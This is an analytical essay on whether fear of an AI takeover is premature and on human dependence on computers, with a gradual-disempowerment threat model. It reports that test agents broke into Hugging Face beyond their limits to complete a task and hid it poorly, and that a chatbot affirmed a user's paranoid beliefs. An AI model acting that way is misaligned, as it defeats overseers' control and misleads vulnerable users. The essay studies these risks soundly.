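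Hardly anyone seems to have followed Whitby and Oliver's advice to limit how widespread the machines become. They proposed sensible precautions but were too optimistic about whether people would take them. This matters because their conclusion that a takeover was improbable depended largely on the assumption that people would avoid clear mistakes.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who had helped start Google Brain and was then at the Chinese company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument that the danger is too far off to worry about. He joked that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People might one day settle Mars and even overcrowd it, but nobody had landed there yet.

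In *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, Sherman (2015) collected similar views from several researchers for Fortune. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, worried about trading programs that crash the economy and power grids that overreact to fluctuations, but thought it unrealistic that computers would suddenly wake up and turn on people. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft expected people to be "very proactive" and therefore to keep control. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the AI company Numenta, said there would be no existential threat in the coming decades and that "we can easily change direction" if one appeared.

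Ng's joke assumes, and Hawkins said openly, that people would have time to respond to the danger from AI. Overpopulation on Mars would develop slowly. A census would reveal it decades in advance, and the colonists would have time to build more housing or stop new arrivals. If the danger from AI is like that, waiting is sensible. But an equally distant danger can arrive with much less notice, and the comparison gives no reason to think that the danger from AI would develop slowly.

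Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur and author who teaches at Stanford, argued against the fear in *Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2017. He described AI as the latest stage in the automation of work, which began with the industrial revolution. He wrote that "there is no 'they'", only a growing collection of tools, although newspapers asked what "they" would think of "us". Kaplan blamed the fear on films and on engineers who gave their machines human faces and voices for publicity. He thought it might delay useful products and lead to bad policy.

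Kaplan came closer to calling the fear irrational than premature, because he saw little evidence that machines would ever have minds. But he took the risk of accidents seriously. If HAL kills its crewmates to avoid being switched off, he wrote, its designers failed to set its priorities properly. He proposed safeguards that someone terrified of a takeover could also have asked for. Autonomous machines would carry a model of the conditions they were designed for and enter a "safe mode" when they strayed outside them. They would also have to pass certification exams before release, as cars undergo crash tests.

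### What Ng and Kaplan say now

In September 2026 Ng told Bloomberg TV that warnings of extinction were "much more science fiction than science". *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng believes the industry stokes the fear for publicity and to shape regulation. In 2023 he told a US Senate forum that big companies wanted rules that would keep out new competitors, and put the chance of extinction from AI at roughly one in ten million over a century. In *AI will not destroy the job market*, he writes that leading labs have a strong incentive to make their technology sound powerful, and that stories about AI taking over are the most extreme example of this.

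Ng does accept that AI has real risks, including cyberattacks. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* reports that he wants the industry to treat them as "practical engineering problems" and improve its testing.

An estimate of one in ten million goes further than calling the fear premature. Out of eight billion people, it amounts to an expected loss of 800 lives in a hundred years, which nobody would need to prepare for now or later. The Korea Times gives Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20% within thirty years, which is at least a million times higher. Ng's suspicion about motives can't settle which estimate is closer to the truth, and Constantin's own outlet found people imitating one another in that month's warnings but no coordinated campaign.

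Kaplan has changed his mind about AI, but he still doubts that it will take over. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk introduces him as someone who has argued that machines may already have reached something like general intelligence. Kaplan says he can't categorically rule out extinction, but he puts it in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. He says OpenAI's test went wrong through "incompetence and negligence", and that the thousand agents in the headlines were one program running many times.

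In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Kaplan points out that the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't pursue plans of their own. They finished the task and reported their results. He is right that a film robot would not do this. But by the standard he set in 2017, the agents had strayed far outside the conditions their designers intended, and no safe mode stopped them. They were out of control even though they broke into the company to finish their task.

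Kaplan also argues that machines can't keep improving themselves forever. In his example, a programmer might cut the time a browser needs to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but can't make it fetch the page before the user asks. So there is a limit, but the browser becomes a hundred times faster before getting near it. Kaplan doesn't try to show that the limit for intelligence is close to the human level, as he would have to do to show that people are safe.

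Kaplan's better point is that delaying or stopping AI could also lead to deaths, because AI might help people develop vaccines and prevent car crashes, which kill more than a million people a year. He supports independent testing and approval of powerful systems, as he supported certification in 2017.

### When the work would have to begin

Hawkins and Ng relied on an assumption about time that can be made exact. Suppose that safeguards against a takeover would take 15 years to develop, and that there is a one-in-ten chance of the danger arriving within 20 years. Waiting five years to begin work would leave that risk unaddressed, because the safeguards would not be ready until year 20 and would help only if the danger came later.

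If that chance is spread evenly over the 20 years, it is half a percentage point a year. Work on safeguards that begins today would be finished in year 15, and there is a 7.5% chance that the danger arrives before then. The chance would be 5% if the work had started five years ago. The table gives the chance that the danger arrives before the safeguards do, assuming that the yearly chance stays the same after year 20.

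| Work begins | 15 years of work, 10% chance within 20 years | 5 years of work, 10% chance within 20 years | 15 years of work, 1% chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0.75% |
| In 5 years | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| In 10 years | 12.5% | 7.5% | 1.25% |

When work on safeguards needs to start depends mostly on how long it will take. If it takes five years, people can start ten years from now and finish at the same time as if it took 15 years and they started today. If the probability of a takeover falls from 10% to 1%, the expected harm from each year of delay falls to a tenth of what it was, so the work may no longer be worth doing, but it would still take just as long.

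The assumption that the danger is spread evenly over the years also matters. If the danger can't come before year 15, work that begins today will be finished in time. Anyone who thinks AI is still primitive will find that later timing more realistic.

It is also sensible to wait for a warning, as Hawkins proposed, if the warning leaves enough time to prepare. But nobody knows how long the preparations would take. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligent system in line with human interests. Until somebody has a plan, it is hard to estimate how long it will take to carry out, so it is also hard to be confident that there is plenty of time.

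The best argument for waiting is that early work may be wasted. Whitby and Oliver thought in 2000 that the technology was too primitive to begin discussing what goals intelligent machines might have. An engineer who had spent the 1960s making Arthur Samuel's checkers program safe would have learned very little about today's language models. The risk of wasted work was a good reason not to panic in 2000, but it is a much weaker reason now that engineers can study machines that break out of their tests.

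### How the forecasts fared

People have both overestimated and underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to the blurb of Warwick's book, robots would have the brain power of a cat by 2002, but nobody had built one by then. Lately, though, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress.

Mathematics is the most striking case. VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which an American institute offered a million dollars. They also gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, whereas the previous year's estimate was 2060. In a similar survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for solving such a mathematical problem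 was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that estimate, although formal validation could take several years.

A panel of experts had come a little closer, with a median forecast in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) of a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That isn't strictly wrong, since they thought it more likely than not, but they evidently didn't expect it within a year.

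Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, but assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have worked well. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

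Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematical problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium-type problem by the end of 2027. Todd has some interest in showing that AI is moving quickly, because he had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. But both predictions were too low, even though he already expected faster progress than most.

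Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. Forecasts for most other tests were fairly close. The clear exception was Cybench, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Cybench tests hacking, which OpenAI's agents also turned out to be good at.

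Most forecasters were right not to expect AI to have large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't.

None of these people was forecasting a takeover, so their errors don't show that one is near. But Whitby and Oliver, and several of the people Sherman quoted, supported their view by citing how much machines still couldn't do, and machines have since learned to do much of it sooner than specialists expected. If specialists can apparently be wrong by 28 years about something as definite as a mathematical proof, their opinion that a takeover is decades away is a poor reason to delay preparing for it.

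### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make a careful case for something like the view that the fear is premature, and their reason for expecting delay doesn't depend on AI being weak. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but which nobody treats as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they insist that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

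Their main claim about timing is that AI's effects on the world can lag behind its abilities by decades. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic program still has to test it, retrain its doctors and settle who is liable for mistakes. Similar bottlenecks throughout the economy slow down harm as well as benefit. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that threats to human existence are valid to worry about and that he is glad people research them. But he expects the large effects to take decades, which leaves people time to shape them.

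This fits the record better than older versions of the argument. Machines have become much more capable and the economy has continued to function, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Their *At a glance* also lists an essay on why no threshold of capability will have sudden effects, and another on why probabilities of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably object to the one-in-ten chance in the example above. But if they are right that nobody can know the probability, then nobody can know that it is low.

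The weak point in this argument is that a dangerous machine may be able to do harm before anyone adopts it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. No customer had bought them and no business had reorganized around them, so the usual bottlenecks to adoption did not apply.

Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this in September 2026. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had given too little weight to how uneven AI's abilities are, and so had underestimated how quickly it could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. Like people who fear a loss of control, they now think new technical and policy measures are urgent.

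They think the rest of their view has held up. People discovered the agents' misbehaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the public reacted fiercely. In their view, AI goes wrong in small ways before large ones, so people get the warning that Hawkins was counting on. They also deny that a rogue agent would inevitably be catastrophic, and prefer to identify particular dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and defend against each.

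The incident is some evidence for this view, because it was a warning and people heeded it. But the agents people catch are bound to be the ones that hide badly, so catching them doesn't show that every dangerous agent will be easy to catch. A warning is also useful only if people have enough time to act on it. Kapoor and Narayanan sensibly propose starting to prepare now, which means that the best-known defenders of the view no longer think it is too early to do so.

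### Whether talk of takeover crowds out other harms

Many critics think the fear is harmful as well as premature, because it distracts people from damage that AI is already doing. Kaplan made this argument in 2017 and again in 2026, and Ng says that talk of extinction distracts from practical safety work. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public assesses extreme risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in which the journal Nature told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

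Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), reports three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in how they were written.

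Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. If talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms, participants who had just read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

On the whole, the headlines about catastrophe didn't make participants less concerned about immediate harms. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the second increase could easily be due to chance. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophic ones, whatever they had read.

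The May experiment produced one contrary result. People who read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual standard for significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests they ran. In June they asked again, with more people, and had everyone rate every kind of harm instead of one picked at random. This time the rating was 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no effect. The June experiment was the better test, so the May result was probably due to chance.

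These experiments are good evidence that reading about a takeover doesn't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They can't show much about newspapers and governments, because participants could rate every danger highly, while newspapers have limited space and governments have limited time. Participants also read only five headlines, and reading them for years might have a different effect. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes herself says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

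*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against the idea that individuals are distracted, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms to society and the environment less visible.

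A little evidence about institutions supports the other side. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, because attention to AI's immediate harms has not fallen as talk of extinction has spread, and in some cases has grown. Critics could still reply that it would have grown faster without that talk. Constantin notes that one paragraph of the European Union's AI Act lists cyberattacks and disinformation alongside loss of control and models that copy themselves. The lawmakers evidently considered both kinds of risk, though the list doesn't show how regulators will divide their time.

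Some precautions also work against both present harms and a takeover. An outside evaluator with full access to a company's systems could check them for both bias and escape attempts. Where the same inspection covers both, fear of a takeover may even help fund work on present harms. The distraction argument is most plausible where the two kinds of work need separate funding, as when a foundation must choose between a study of biased hiring software and a study of superintelligence.

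## The view that the fear points to real dependence on computers

On this view, people who say that computers will rule us may be wrong about computers, but they have noticed that they can no longer do without them. They describe this dependence as slavery because they have no better picture for it. Because the dependence already exists, it matters much less whether machines will ever want power or how many decades that might take. The open questions are how deep the dependence goes and whether people really depend on the machines or on whoever controls them.

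### A hospital loses its computers

Nurses in a hospital might read patients' records on screens and take drugs from automated cabinets, which unlock only when the record system shows a valid prescription. If that system failed, they could lose access to both the records and the drugs.

When a hospital's computers fail, some work stops at once. The drug cabinets stay locked until somebody finds the pharmacy's key, nobody can look up who is allergic to penicillin, and surgeons postpone operations because they can't open the scans. The hospital literally depends on its computers, and it could measure that dependence by counting cancelled appointments and late doses.

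Other work could continue without the computers if the staff still knew how to do it. Older nurses can start paper charts, but some of their younger colleagues have never calculated a drip rate by hand. The pharmacy may also have let go the assistants who used to carry drugs to the wards. The hospital managed all this before it bought the computers, but the old paper forms alone won't restore its ability to do so.

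People also talk about the system as if it made the decisions itself. The week before, a nurse had told a patient that he couldn't have a stronger painkiller because "the computer won't allow it". In fact, a committee of doctors and pharmacists had decided that the drug needed a second signature, and a programmer had entered their rule. The patient saw no point in arguing with a cabinet, though he might have objected if he had known that a committee made the rule.

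When the hospital's computer breaks down, people are freer in one respect, because the nurse can then fetch the painkiller with a key and a colleague's agreement. But the patients as a whole are worse off, which is not what we would expect if the computer were really a tyrant. People may say that the computer runs the hospital because it stops them from doing things, in which case they want less of it, or because they can't cope without it, in which case they need it to keep running.

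### Butler's domesticated humans

In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young sheep farmer who had been reading Darwin. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever, and argued that people were making their own successors as rulers of the earth, since every day they gave machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves.

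Butler thought people would become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably be better off. He expected the machines to be kind rather than revolt, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. He added that this need would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, and that people were eager to help them do so.

The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine. Butler expected readers to object that this was impossible, and replied that if so, "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This doesn't follow, because dependence gives power to whoever controls the supply, and in Butler's day, as in the hospital, that was always a person. A diabetic can't live without insulin, and a company that makes it could use her need to extract money or obedience, but the insulin itself has no power over her. In the same way,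 the cabinets have no power over the hospital, but their supplier could double the price of maintenance once the staff have forgotten how to work without them.

Butler also tried out the opposite view in a second newspaper article and, according to his preface to *Erewhon*, reused it for a few pages of the novel. In those pages, a writer argues that tools are extra limbs, so a man with a spade has a longer forearm. An earlier writer in the novel warns that people would be extinct in six weeks if they lost all their machines and the knowledge of how to make more. The two writers hardly disagree about the facts, because people can depend on an arm, and find losing it a disaster, without thinking of it as a master.

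### Forster's Mending Apparatus

In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine feeds them, houses them and carries their conversations. Vashti is content with this life, but her son Kuno, who has been to the surface, tells her that people built the Machine to do their will and can no longer make it do so. He adds that it would let them die if it could work without them. Butler also thought that people and machines would need each other, but he expected the machines to treat people kindly.

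People in the story come to depend on the Machine without anyone seizing power. They first give up the respirators that let them breathe on the surface, because fashionable thinkers find trips there vulgar. A few lecturers complain that they can no longer visit what they lecture about, then find that they can assemble a lecture on the sea from other people's lectures. Each worker also understands his own part of the Machine better and his neighbour's part less, until nobody understands the whole.

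When sighs spoil her music, Vashti complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She threatens to go to the Central Committee, but learns that her complaint must go through the committee she is complaining about. In time she hears the sighs as part of the melody, just as other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bathwater. Then their beds fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Later, communication fails everywhere at once, and crowds fill the tunnels, some of them screaming for the respirators they had given up.

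Forster exaggerates by giving the whole world a single machine with no backup. But he saw that the worst failures also disable the means of repair, as when a hospital keeps its emergency telephone numbers on the network that has just gone down. Vashti literally depends on the Machine because she will die without its air, but until then her daily frustration comes from a different problem, a badly run committee.

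### How a computer becomes indispensable

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote Eliza, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. He was startled when many users became convinced that it could feel empathy, and he became one of the best-known critics of his own field. *Eliza's World* (Carr, 2008) quotes the central passage of Weizenbaum's book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Weizenbaum wrote that once a computer is thoroughly enmeshed in a structure, nobody can remove it without fatally damaging the whole. He admitted that this was virtually a tautology, but thought it useful because it reminds people that they may not be able to reverse the decision to introduce a computer.

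He also argued that society after the war did not need the computer to survive. American government and business adopted it enthusiastically, and it became essential only to the society that computers had helped to shape. Suppose the hospital's computers let the same number of clerks handle twice as many patients, so the hospital takes twice as many. It now can't manage without the computers. Its managers may conclude that they never had a choice, even though the hospital ran on paper when it had fewer patients.

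Langdon Winner, a political theorist, also thought that people who feel technology is out of control have noticed something real. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he described "reverse adaptation", in which people change their aims to suit the means they have. For example, a record system can easily count the minutes a nurse spends with each patient but can't measure the patient's comfort. If managers start judging nurses by the minutes, the nurses will hurry, and in time people will come to think that a good nurse is a quick one. Because nobody decided to change the standard, it feels as if the machine changed it.

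*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites Winner in explaining technological determinism, the theory that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adjust. Winner's own title sounds fatalistic, but his remedy assumes that people can intervene. He proposed "epistemological Luddism", which meant deliberately disconnecting a technology for a while, without smashing it, to learn what people had come to rely on. A hospital could do this by switching off its record system for an afternoon, with extra staff on hand. It would find out which drugs it can't reach, who can't calculate a dose, and which rules that seemed to come from the software were actually set by a committee.

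### The outage of July 2024

Something like Winner's experiment happened by accident on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but as with Forster's Mending Apparatus, the means of repair was itself impaired. Many of the crashed computers couldn't stay on long enough to download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

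Researchers at the University of California San Diego later checked the internet-facing services of 2,232 American hospitals and found signs of disruption that day at 759 of them, about a third. They published the results in JAMA Network Open in 2025. Because they were looking from outside, they couldn't tell whether a particular hospital used CrowdStrike's software, so some of the disruptions may have had other causes. CrowdStrike disputed the findings. The study counted services that went down and didn't measure harm to patients.

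Even so, the outage is good evidence of literal dependence. A small share of the world's computers caused trouble on several continents because they belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals and all failed together. A hospital whose computers fail can borrow drugs from its neighbour or send patients there, but not if the neighbour uses the same software and its computers have failed too. Most of the computers were running again within a week, and hospitals that could still work on paper did so. The outage therefore provided very little evidence about whether people were losing the skills to work on paper.

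### Skills that fade, and skills nobody learns

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a study of doctors in Poland. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and AI can now mark suspicious spots on the video. Four centres introduced such a system in late 2021. In a 2025 paper in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at these centres did without AI in the three months before and after its introduction.

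Before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points is about one patient in 17, though the true drop could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Some adenomas become cancers, so a drop of this size matters if AI caused it.

Using AI may not have weakened the doctors' skills. Patients weren't randomly assigned, so the later ones may simply have had fewer adenomas. The centres also did more colonoscopies after the AI arrived (1,382, including those done with AI, against 795 before), so tired doctors may have missed more adenomas. When the doctors did use AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. AI usually helps doctors find more, so this suggests that something else had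 changed too. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have been paying less attention, which they could correct more quickly.

A randomized experiment gives firmer evidence about skills that people never acquire. In a 2025 study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students who could ask it for anything did 48% better on the practice problems than students with only their books, but 17% worse on an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm.

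Institutions probably have a bigger problem with people who never learned a skill than with people who forgot it. A nurse who once calculated doses by hand can refresh her memory in an afternoon. If a whole generation of nurses has never done it, the hospital needs teachers, and the people who could have taught them may have retired.

### Handing over decisions

People can also come to rely on AI for judgments about their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They defined people as disempowered in a situation if they have false beliefs about it, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The researchers couldn't see most users' values, so they mainly measured the potential for each of these, as when someone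 asks an AI to decide whether he is a good person.

One version of Claude discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger version rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe problem was distortion of reality, for example when Claude confirmed a user's belief that the government was plotting against him. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 like this daily.

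They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In about one conversation in 5,600, users had apparently taken an action that didn't reflect their values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted and then regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me". This figure probably misses many cases, because most people who regret taking advice don't go back and tell the chatbot.

Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest potential for disempowerment, with about 8% rated moderate or severe, compared with under 1% in software development. The potential was also higher among users who relied heavily on Claude. The researchers rated reliance as moderate if a user had difficulty functioning without AI, and severe if the user could not get through the day without it. Severe reliance was rare, though it occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. In a separate set of conversations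 that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher approval rate than average. Such conversations also became more common in this set between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed.

The sample is very large, but the ratings are less precise than they look. Claude's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test because, on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level in every case except the severe ones. The researchers also saw only single conversations, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was gradually losing the ability to write to a girlfriend or judge a friend's character. Their results show that a small share of people hand over very personal decisions and that many of them like doing so.

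### Whether dependence explains the fear

If people fear machines because they sense their own dependence, the most dependent people should be the most afraid, but most of the evidence suggests otherwise. *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It* (2025), a study from Reichman University in Israel, links frequent use of AI with high dependency but not with anxiety. It also describes a U-shaped pattern in which moderate users are the least anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about frequent users. Anthropic's American poll is also evidence against the prediction, since people who worried about dependency tended to expect to miss AI less.

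In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti depends on the Machine even for air, yet she bursts out laughing when her son tells her that it is stopping. Perhaps people notice dependence mainly while they still remember living without it, or when they see it in somebody else. This is plausible, but if both fear and calm can count as signs of dependence, neither is much use as evidence of it. There is good reason to think that people depend on computers, but much less to think that this dependence is what makes them talk of robots taking over.

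### People have always relied on tools

Kevin Kelly, who helped found Wired magazine, answered Weizenbaum by taking the passage that Carr had quoted and replacing "computer" with "printing". The passage still made sense, because printing is also enmeshed in everything and impossible to remove, even though society could have survived without it. Kelly noted that even Plato had worried about what writing would do to memory. People lost something when they stopped memorizing long poems, but Kelly thought they were better off overall. He concluded that people shouldn't worry when a technology becomes indispensable and irreversible, and if anything should celebrate it.

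The first half of this is right. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about sailors who navigate by GPS and have lost the skill of steering by the stars, but who still choose where to go and can still get there. Kelly is too quick to celebrate, though. Asbestos also became part of buildings all over the world, and being hard to remove did not make it a better material. Whether people can reverse their reliance matters because they may later find that it was a mistake.

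Reversing dependence on computers usually causes some disruption, which tends to increase the longer the dependence lasts. Suppose a hospital gives out 6,000 doses a day using automated dispensing cabinets. In the first year, its staff could still give out 4,000 by hand. Ten years later, after retirements and without practice, they can manage only 2,000. A one-day failure now delays 4,000 doses instead of 2,000, although the cabinets are no less reliable than before.

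Suppose also that the hospital could have kept its staff at the old standard for $200,000 a year in drills and spare workers. If the cabinets fail for one day every five years, it would spend $1 million to deliver 2,000 more doses on time, or $500 each. Most managers would refuse, and they might be right, since the money could save more patients elsewhere. But if the failure lasts a week, the same $1 million delivers 14,000 more doses on time, at about $71 each. Letting a skill go is therefore often reasonable when failures are short and rare, but not when they are long.

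Each hospital can also make this calculation correctly and still leave the country vulnerable. A manager who expects to borrow nurses from a nearby hospital has no reason to train her own, but that hospital's manager may be expecting to borrow hers. Returning to an older method also becomes harder when the population has grown beyond what that method can support. A city that has grown because of electric pumps cannot go back to wells, even if many people still know how to dig them.

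In all these cases people still run the hospital and can decide to pay for the drills. The reliance would be much harder to reverse if they could no longer make that decision.

### When institutions no longer need people

Butler's machines were kind to people because they needed them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask what would happen if the institutions that people live under stopped needing them. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any machine rebelling or even wanting power. Their argument has six premises:

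1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence become weaker.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
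5. The damage spreads, because a company with more economic power can buy political influence and use it to gain more economic power.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

A hospital serves its patients partly because doctors are kind and the law requires it. But it also needs nurses, who can strike, and patients or insurers, who pay. The government wants it to work because sick people don't pay much tax. If AI did most of the work in the hospital and everywhere else, a strike would have little effect, most patients would have no wages, and the government would lose little tax when they fell ill. Everybody might still be kind, but they would have fewer selfish reasons to keep the hospital open.

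Kulveit and colleagues support the premise about need with figures and history. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%, so the economy today consists largely of people making things for other people. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to educate people and extend their rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Some governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and are less responsive to them. Even harmful ideologies have had a limit, since an idea that destroys everyone who believes it has no one left to spread it. If AI could spread the idea, that limit would disappear.

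The oil states are the closest thing to a real test of the argument, and they support it only partly. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, presumably because it already had strong institutions when the oil was found. A country with strong institutions might also remain a democracy if it stopped needing workers. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to run the schools, the army and the oil platforms, so it hasn't faced the situation the argument describes.

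People would have reasons to let this happen at each step. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a competitor that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Obvious remedies could also make things worse. For example, if people lost their wages and the state supported them with taxes on AI, they could still buy food, but they would depend entirely on the state, which would no longer rely on them.

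In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are comfortable but have very little say, like Butler's horses. In the worse one, people can't afford necessities even though the economy is booming, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome would count as a takeover, as would complete "cultural reliance", because people couldn't take the power back. Talk of machines ruling us would then no longer distort our dependence on them.

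### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks the economic part of the argument fails. In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that people own the capital. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners, who can have AI invest it. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between endless copies would push those wages down, and governments could tax what remained. If most people lost their economic power, it would go to other people rather than to AI.

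Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the courts and governments that enforce it. Workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, unlike people who had nothing else. People may also own something in name only. For example, the British tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has no say in how the government spends the money. This example illustrates empty ownership well, but it is a poor example of gradual loss because English kings gave up their power after a civil war, an execution and a revolution.

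Davidson also argues that in the convincing versions of the story, either AI doesn't properly serve people's interests or a few people end up in charge. Presidents and heads of AI companies could ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. He guesses that everybody losing power even after engineers have worked out how to make AI do what its developers want is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from badly aligned AI.

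That number is only a guess, and the two sides also mean different things by AI that serves people's interests. An AI that serves a ministry may protect the ministry's budget against the minister. But Davidson is probably right about leaders, who have strong reasons to keep control and the means to do it. This should be less comforting to everyone else. If a few hundred people owned the machines that did all the work, the rest would be like the patient who couldn't get his painkiller, blaming the computer for a rule that a person had made.

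Davidson adds that letting AI make decisions could be good, because people are selfish and often incompetent. Letting machines decide is already good in some cases. For example, a nurse would want a hospital's drug cabinet to block a morphine dose ten times the normal size. But the hospital can still change the cabinet's settings if they turn out to be wrong. The case for handing over decisions is much weaker when nobody can take back control.

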